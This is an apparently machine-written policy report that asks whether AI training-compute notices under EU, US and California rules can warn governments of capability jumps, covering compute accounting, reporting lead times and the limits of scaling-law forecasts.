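# Training-compute notices as an early warning of jumps in frontier AI capability

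## What a training-compute notice is and what it could warn of

A training-compute notice is a report in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer tells a government that it has used, or plans to use, more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Passing that amount, called the compute threshold, brings a legal duty. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations; a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26. Because a notice can arrive before training begins, it could serve as an early warning. A government that learns of an unusually large training run might expect unusually capable AI to follow. Whether it should depends on how closely capability depends on computation and on what causes sudden advances.

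Suppose a developer notifies a government office that it will start a training run of 3×10^26 operations next month. The official who reads the notice learns the size of the run but has to infer what the finished model will be able to do.

### Operations, training and use

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then correspond to the car's speed.

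One Nvidia A100, a processor that many developers have used for AI, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an analysis of the American and European rules. At that rate, the invented run would occupy 100,000 such chips for about sixteen weeks. Newer chips are faster, though few chips reach their rated speed in practice.

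Most of those operations traditionally go into pre-training, the first of several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the last stage with a system that plans a holiday, and the example also fits the earlier stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data, including travel guides and railway timetables. The model learns to predict such material and picks up geography, transport and cuisine in the process. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training covers all later training. For instance, the developer might use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for itineraries that people prefer and penalising it for impossible connections.

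Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a traveller asks for a three-day itinerary for Lisbon and the model writes one. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can together use more than training did. So-called reasoning systems use more compute per request because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

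### Why governments chose compute

Before a model exists, a government can ask how much computation the developer intends to use, even though it cannot yet test the model or count its users. The developer already knows this figure because it calculates it for its own budget. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data) and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens, this gives 3×10^26 FLOP, the figure in the invented notice. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for such a run would cost roughly $210 million, excluding salaries and experiments.

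Compute is also easier to measure than the obvious alternative, test scores. Scores shift with the wording of the questions and rise if the questions have leaked into the training data. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal limit on scores could train a model to reach a particular score, whereas using less compute to stay below a compute limit would produce a worse model if the methods were the same. Compute still lacks an agreed accounting standard, so two honest developers could report different totals for similar runs.

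Outsiders can check part of the figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could estimate the rough number of operations from the bill without seeing the model or its data. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the limits of this check depend on whether anyone can monitor the computing resources a developer uses. A company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud bill to inspect. A high threshold also appealed to lawmakers because it puts the cost of paperwork on companies that can afford it and spares universities and small firms.

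Training-compute notices can warn of jumps in capability only if compute is related to capability. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, the size of its prediction errors. Using more compute to train larger models on more data has lowered loss along a fairly smooth curve, and lower loss has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks.

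Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance differences for the best models, but only 32% of the variation across all 809. Even after allowing for developer and release date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute, measured by test scores, as those at the 10th.

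This is moderately good news for an official, since notices concern the largest runs, where the link has been strongest. But the study relies mainly on one test, and its data end in March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when models are run. A notice that counts mainly pre-training would capture less of what drives those gains.

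### How the idea reached law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first measure to put a compute threshold into effect. It required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. The drafters were aiming at future systems, and by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set a lower threshold of 10^25, which already covered several models. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold that year, but the governor vetoed it.

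A new American president took office in January 2025 and revoked the order. Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, relays an estimate that the largest training runs likely passed the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP during 2025. In June of that year, Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers against relying on training compute alone, in work that the governor of California had requested after his veto.

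### What counts as a capability jump

Companies and newspapers call many new models leaps, so a warning system needs a definition of a jump that someone can check afterwards. A capability jump is an improvement in what the best AI systems can do, overall or in one domain, that is clearly larger than expected from the recent trend.

A broad index is the natural measure of a jump in overall capability. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score per model. An analyst can fit a line to the scores of recent leading models and extend it to the release date of a new one. The new model is a jump if its score is above the line by clearly more than earlier leading models deviated from it. A record score that falls on the line does not count, because it was expected from the trend. The analyst has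 to set the margin beforehand, or almost any release could qualify.

An average over many tests can hide a change in one dangerous skill, so the definition also includes a first success on a security-related task after earlier attempts failed. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos on its cyber range, a simulated corporate network that a tester tries to break into. City AM reported in *AI security officials warn on Anthropic model as Bank to hold meeting* that Mythos was the first model to complete the range in full.

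Some researchers doubt that such breaks are real. The classic example of a break is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, then performance rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Sceptics argue that a test which accepts only the exact answer hides gradual improvement until the model gets the whole answer right. Heim and Koessler allow for this, noting that jumps may be only apparent, depending on how finely one measures.

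The objection is sound as an account of learning, but the security problem remains. A bank cares whether an intruder gets in, because an attack that nearly works takes no money. The objection also suggests that finer measurements might reveal an approaching success, and the British government's figures give some support to this. *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, in Computer Weekly, cites the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight months. Someone following that trend might have expected a first success around the time it came.

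### What officials would do with a warning

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government set up a unit to forecast security-relevant capabilities and alert national security advisers. It also calls for response plans with set triggers, and regular drills to test the plans. A compute notice is an obvious candidate for a trigger if it provides enough information to justify the effort.

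The response to Mythos shows what that effort involves. The AI Security Institute tested the model with early access from Anthropic. On 15 April the British minister Liz Kendall told business leaders in an open letter to strengthen their defences. Financial regulators planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's latest AI model 'Mythos' triggers urgent risk review by UK regulators*. The governor of the Bank of England asked Anthropic to address the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, as Mint reported in *Anthropic will brief world's most powerful financial watchdog on Mythos AI*.

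The letter and the briefings all came after Anthropic had announced a working model. Defenders owed whatever time they had largely to Anthropic's decision to restrict access. *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* (The Paypers) describes a programme that gave about 40 organisations early use of Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses before comparable models became widely available. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said most organisations could not patch their systems quickly enough if someone used Mythos for mass attacks.

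Lead time, the interval between a notice and the moment the new capability exists or is in use, determines which of these steps a government can take. Two weeks is enough to arrange a briefing but not to repair old banking software. In the invented case, a month's notice and sixteen weeks of training would give the government nearly five months before post-training began. It could use that time to book testers and negotiate early access, but this would take up scarce staff time and ministerial attention for a model that might turn out to be ordinary.

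### Three questions about a notice

Discussions of compute thresholds tend to conflate three questions, though answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two. The questions are whether a notice identifies which models deserve scrutiny, whether it predicts how capable a model will be, and whether it predicts a jump in capability.

Heim and Koessler regard a compute threshold as an initial filter that picks out a few models for closer examination, and they caution against using it for more than that. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They would therefore base most decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree. A crude filter is acceptable because the tests that follow can clear a harmless model.

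To predict a model's abilities from its training compute, an official needs to know how abilities change with the number of operations used in training. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can estimate a model's improvement before they pay for the training run. However, they can predict only the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) this reliably, while an official needs to know whether the model can, for example, break into a network.

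Predicting a jump is harder still, and even a perfect curve would not be enough. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the largest run was 10^26 FLOP at some point in 2025, growth at that rate would produce a run of 3×10^26 about ten months later. The invented notice, arriving in the second half of 2026, would then report a run of roughly the expected size, and the best forecast from compute alone would be a model on the trend line. The same notice two months after the first 10^26 run would have been a stronger sign of a jump. An advance from better methods would not show in the compute figure. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Mythos to exploit software, and attributes the skill to general improvements in reasoning and programming. Even an accurate count of operations would not have indicated that the model would be skilled at cyberattacks.

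One way to test a warning is to check it against past cases. A notice followed by a jump in capability is a hit, a notice followed by no jump is a false alarm, and a jump with no notice before it is a miss. Heim and Koessler use related terms when they describe thresholds as potentially overinclusive or underinclusive, but they are judging whether the rule catches risky models. A notice about a model that deserves scrutiny still counts as a false alarm here if the model's abilities were in line with the trend.

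Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose developers file a notice for each of twenty leading models, and two of the twenty turn out to be jumps. The system has missed neither jump, but the chance that any one notice concerns a jump is one in ten, the same chance an official would have assigned to a leading model without a notice.

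## Reading the notice: what is reported, when, and how compute is counted

What the figure in the invented notice means depends on the law under which the developer filed it, because laws differ on when a developer has to report, what the report must contain and which operations count toward the total. The American rules went no further than a first survey of companies. The European rules apply today, although the European Commission, which enforces them, could not impose fines until August 2026.

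### The American order and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about AI models and hardware. Companies had to report if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. They had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it against intruders, who owned the model's weights (the parameter values that training produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

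The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a standing procedure in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. A company would email BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would separately survey companies about models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold. A company would also email BIS about a new cluster if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its network carried more than 300 gigabits per second. The order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical checks on compute rules.

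The proposal required that first email only to identify the planned activity, so a company could have reported a run above 10^26 operations without giving the total. The details would have come later, in answers to questions from BIS. Companies would have had 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. BIS would have had to ask about the topics in the order, chiefly training activities, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. It could also have asked about other topics. Officials trying to forecast capability would have needed to do so, because the required topics did not explicitly include the size of the model, the amount of data or the test scores the developer expected.

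After its first filing, a company had to file again in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had no large run or cluster to report. This would have helped with early warning because a company's statement that it plans no run above 10^26 operations in the next six months lets an official rule one out. An official can't draw that conclusion from silence if the company has no duty to file.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. It would have kept the filings confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry. Outsiders therefore could not have checked how often a notice preceded a jump in capability.

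Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Proposed rulemaking under Biden's order stopped the same day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The policy database AGORA still lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits Biden's order with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable. The evidence for that is thin, since the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a survey but no company was ever required to send it a quarterly notice.

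California has since adopted the federal threshold, but it does not require developers to announce training runs. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

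### The European two-week duty

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026, shows the same deadline after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

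Since developers budget their compute in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the compute it actually uses, including in any later training of the same model. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing it.

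A European notice has to contain more than the American email. The developer states its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explains how it calculated it. It does not have to predict the model's capabilities unless it disputes the classification. A developer that claims its model is less capable than the presumption implies should supply any actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the architecture, number of parameters, amount of data, training techniques and expected tool use. This makes the notice less useful as an early warning, because the Commission receives the fullest forecasts for models that their developers consider unremarkable, while a developer that expects a breakthrough can send only the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it.

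The first European notices should have arrived in August 2025. The duty to notify took effect on 2 August, and the Commission expected developers already training or planning a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to notify it. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

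Very little is public about any notices the European Commission has received. In its published answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission reports that its AI Office has received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, but it gives no number of notices and names no model. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the answer nor the Article 52 page mentions a published list. Without the dates of notices, an outsider cannot work out how much lead time the Commission had before any particular release.

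### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One is a rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

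This formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. Suppose an official knows that a model has one trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, but not that it uses only a twentieth of its parameters for each token. The official would calculate 3×10^26 FLOP when the true figure was 1.5×10^25.

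The total also doesn't show how the developer divided its compute between model size and data. In two of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3×10^23 FLOP, and one with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens used 1.5×10^23. A notice that gave only these totals would not show that the second model is more than four times as large.

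The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 50% the total is about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 40% it would be about 5.3×10^23 FLOP.

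An inspector with a cloud bill can verify the chip-hours but has to take the utilisation largely on trust. The definition also allows developers to report different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The chips perform those operations twice, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repetition. A developer that measures everything its chips do will therefore report more compute than one that applies the formula to the model.

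Using both methods can expose mistakes, but the Commission requires only one. For example, if a developer counted a sparse model as a dense one, the model would seem to need far more chip time than the developer had booked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the European nor the American rules established an independent technical way to confirm the reported figure.

### How much warning the deadlines give

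The hardware formula also shows when a run will cross a threshold. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, the American reporting line, would need about 101,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second, so it reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It reaches 10^25 in just under three days and 3×10^26 in 87 days.

The table applies different reporting duties to that 87-day run. In the first two rows, the developer reports on the day it crosses the threshold. The other rows use the European deadline and the proposed American calendar.

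| Duty to report | Latest day of notice | Pre-training left |
|---|---|---|
| On crossing 10^26 FLOP | Day 29 | 58 days |
| On crossing 10^25 FLOP | Day 3 | 84 days |
| EU: two weeks after an estimate made as the run starts | Day 14 | 73 days |
| US proposal: run planned six months ahead | About three months before the start | All 87 days |
| US proposal: run decided and started just after a filing date | Day 90 | None |

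Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 26 days of lead time. Requiring notice when a run is planned, rather than when it crosses the threshold, can add months, so the wording of the duty affects lead time more than the size of the threshold does. The American proposal would have required the earliest notice. A run planned at least six months in advance would have first appeared in an email three to six months before it started.

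The last row shows the weakness of a fixed calendar. A company that decided on 16 April to train immediately would not have had to send its next email until 15 July, three days after this cluster would have finished pre-training. Few companies could assemble 100,000 chips at short notice, but one that already had them could have changed its plans and done this without breaking the rule.

The duty to report clusters partly covers that gap, since a company needs the chips before it can start the run. It gives officials the longest lead time but the vaguest information, because the same cluster could train one very large model, train several smaller ones or serve customers. A cluster below the speed threshold can also complete a large run. For example, 78,000 H100s have a peak of about 7.7×10^19 FLOP/s, which is too slow to report, but at 40% utilisation they would complete a run of 3×10^26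 FLOP in sixteen weeks.

### What goes into the total

The American proposal defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", including reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, its threshold applied to a training run, while the European threshold applies to all the compute that goes into a model. If a developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reasoning training, the total under the European rule is 1.2×10^26. The American text is unclear on whether this is one run above the threshold or two below it. An Epoch AI article, written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes the American approach as adding the two stages together.

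Other differences concern the work around training. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex to its guidelines lists exceptions.

| Compute spent on | US proposal (2024) | Commission guidelines (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted as training, perhaps as a separate run | Added to the total |
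| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training a distillation teacher | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Not mentioned | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not mentioned | Left out if they yield only lessons for people |

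Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied heavily on such data, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI, which regards this as a relatively extreme case. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. Compute for private synthetic data is also hard to count. A developer that obtains text from another company's model may not know how many parameters that model has, and so has to guess how many operations it used to generate each word.

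Rollouts are the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, which the developer's software then scores. Whether developers count discarded rollouts can matter more than any other detail of that stage. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and then trains on the best ten. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If one unit is one operation per parameter for every token in one answer, writing all 100 answers takes 200 units and training on ten takes 60, for a total of 260. A developer that counted only the training would report 60. The Commission uses the same ratio, 100 samples with ten kept, to explain why developers must include discarded synthetic data. The same reasoning applies to rollouts, but the annex does not mention them, so a developer could argue for the lower number.

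When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, so a dispute about the rest could change the total by a tenth at most. It is no longer safe to assume that limit. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

Distillation produces the largest gap. A smaller model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger teacher, and the Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. DistilBERT took 3% of the compute its teacher used. Including the teacher's compute would have raised its total about 34-fold. At the same ratio, a student of a 3×10^26 FLOP model would need only 9×10^24 FLOP and would fall below the European threshold.

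Still, there are reasons for the exclusion. One teacher can train many students, and if each student's count included the teacher's whole total, a small chatbot could be recorded as a very large training run. When a company distils its own notified model, the original notice may also cover the new version, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle.

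The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models, which supply the scores in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects to such omissions but does not estimate how much compute they leave out. It also points to Kimi K2, whose developer had models write entire practice environments for the later stages of training, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Existing counting rules are unclear about such work.

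Failed runs are the only item for which the American proposal might have produced a notice when the European rule would not. BIS would have required developers to report any run above 10^26 operations, whether or not it produced a usable model. The European count excludes work that contributes only through what people learn from it, and an abandoned run seems to fall under that exclusion. But if the developer resumed training from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the operations used to produce that copy would count towards the new total.

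An official can judge which of these gaps matter by converting them into time, using Heim and Koessler's estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A 30% understatement equals a little over two months of that growth, and leaving out synthetic data on the scale of phi-4's equals about two months. Omitting a teacher model on the scale of DistilBERT's equals two and a half years. Apart from those over distillation, most counting disputes are therefore small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast.

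Officials read each notice against earlier ones, so changes to the rules could make notices harder to compare. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The annex appears unchanged since July 2025. The AI Office has since published answers to frequent questions, including how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, and the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no change to what developers count.

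### The invented notice

In the invented notice, dated 15 October 2026, a developer tells a government office that it plans to start pre-training a model in mid-November and expects to use 3.0×10^26 FLOP. The developer's previous model, a year older, used 10^26 FLOP.

The notice gives two estimates of training compute, one based on the model and one on the hardware. The model will be dense, with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens. The developer will train it for sixteen weeks on 78,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, at 40% utilisation. Both estimates come to 3.0×10^26 FLOP. Pre-training should end in early March 2027. The run will pass 10^25 FLOP on its fourth day and 10^26 shortly before Christmas, so an office notified only after a run had passed 10^26 would learn of this one more than two months after the October notice.

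The figure covers pre-training alone. The developer has not decided how much reasoning training will follow or how much synthetic data it will generate. If it used as much compute on synthetic data, relative to pre-training, as phi-4's developer did, and as much on reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, the full European count would be about 4.4×10^26.

The threefold increase over the previous model looks like the most useful fact in the notice, but it is imprecise. If each total is off by up to 30%, the new run could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6 times the size of the old one. The errors would partly cancel if the developer used the same method both times, so the official should first ask how the developer counted the 10^26.

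## Forecasting capability from the reported compute

To use the hypothetical notice as a warning, an official has to infer from 3.0×10^26 FLOP that, for example, the model will probably be able to break into a corporate network. No study directly connects compute to such an ability, but researchers have separately measured how compute affects prediction error, how prediction error affects test scores, and how well test scores indicate dangerous abilities. The link between compute and prediction error is by far the strongest of the three.

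### From compute to prediction error

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one equation to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the larger model that the team then built to test its conclusions:

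L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or prediction error, at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from actual training runs. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two extra errors shrink as N and D grow.

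Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A developer with ten times the compute could multiply both the parameters and the tokens by about 3.2, which would give a loss of 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. The total loss falls by only 4%, but the part above the irreducible 1.69 falls by nearly 30%.

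Those constants later turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the equation with the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants, and its fitting software had stopped too early, as the team confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the equation predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92.

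For the invented run, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.870, compared with 1.881 for the developer's previous model if that model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The original constants give 1.784 and 1.801. Changing the constants therefore moves the forecast for the invented run by 0.086, at least five times the improvement predicted by either version. Both versions predict a small improvement, but neither gives a dependable figure for the loss itself. The invented run is also about 500 times the size of Chinchilla's, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts get worse as the compute gap between the runs used to fit it and the run being forecast grows.

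Capability also depends on how a developer divides its compute between model size and training data. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher, even though notices for the two models would have reported the same compute.

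That surprise is less likely now, because developers know that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes as runs grow because α and β are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that some developers deliberately use more data than this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The invented run has 50 tokens per parameter, which adds only about 0.001 to its loss by the corrected formula.

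### From prediction error to test scores

A loss of 1.87 does not directly measure whether a model can write software or answer chemistry questions. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a developer can forecast some test scores before training finishes. OpenAI used smaller models that it had trained in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It first forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to the smaller models and extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the run began, and GPT-4's final loss matched it closely.

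OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low success rates are hard to measure. It therefore can't forecast abilities that no earlier model has shown, which are the ones that matter most for a warning.

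OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 Technical Report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report gives no advance forecast for the professional exams it describes. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

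A government office could not have made OpenAI's forecasts from a notice. OpenAI had a series of small models built by the same method and could run any test on them, while the office would have had only one number, the reported compute. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its public report, so outsiders could not reproduce the forecasts afterwards.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why test scores follow compute less closely than loss does. The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly the result correlated with training compute. To score a question, the tester starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. The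 tester then rescales the probabilities of just the listed options to add up to 100%, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

Each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakens the link to compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions reached that level, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the share further. The link weakens because the later measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%, but also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 10% to 35%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer.

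*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The details of a test can also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices and different models.

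These results may exaggerate the problem for a notice about a very large run. The second study's models had at most a billion parameters, a thousandth as many as the invented model. Averages are also easier to forecast than individual tasks, because some of the errors cancel. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 study by David Owen found that training compute predicts benchmark performance moderately well. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and they are especially difficult to forecast before the steep part begins. An official faces this difficulty when forecasting a dangerous ability that models have barely started to show.

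In the largest recent study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a line that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. At 10^24 FLOP, the line was at 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They then checked whether lines drawn from one period's models still held for the next period's.

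On four of the six benchmarks, the lines stayed accurate to within two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding them. This is encouraging evidence that compute sets a fairly stable limit on some abilities, but two details weaken it as a basis for early warning. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, and a flat line that ignored compute was not much worse, missing by 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested the lines only within the range of compute that both periods covered, while a notice about an unusually large run concerns a model beyond that range.

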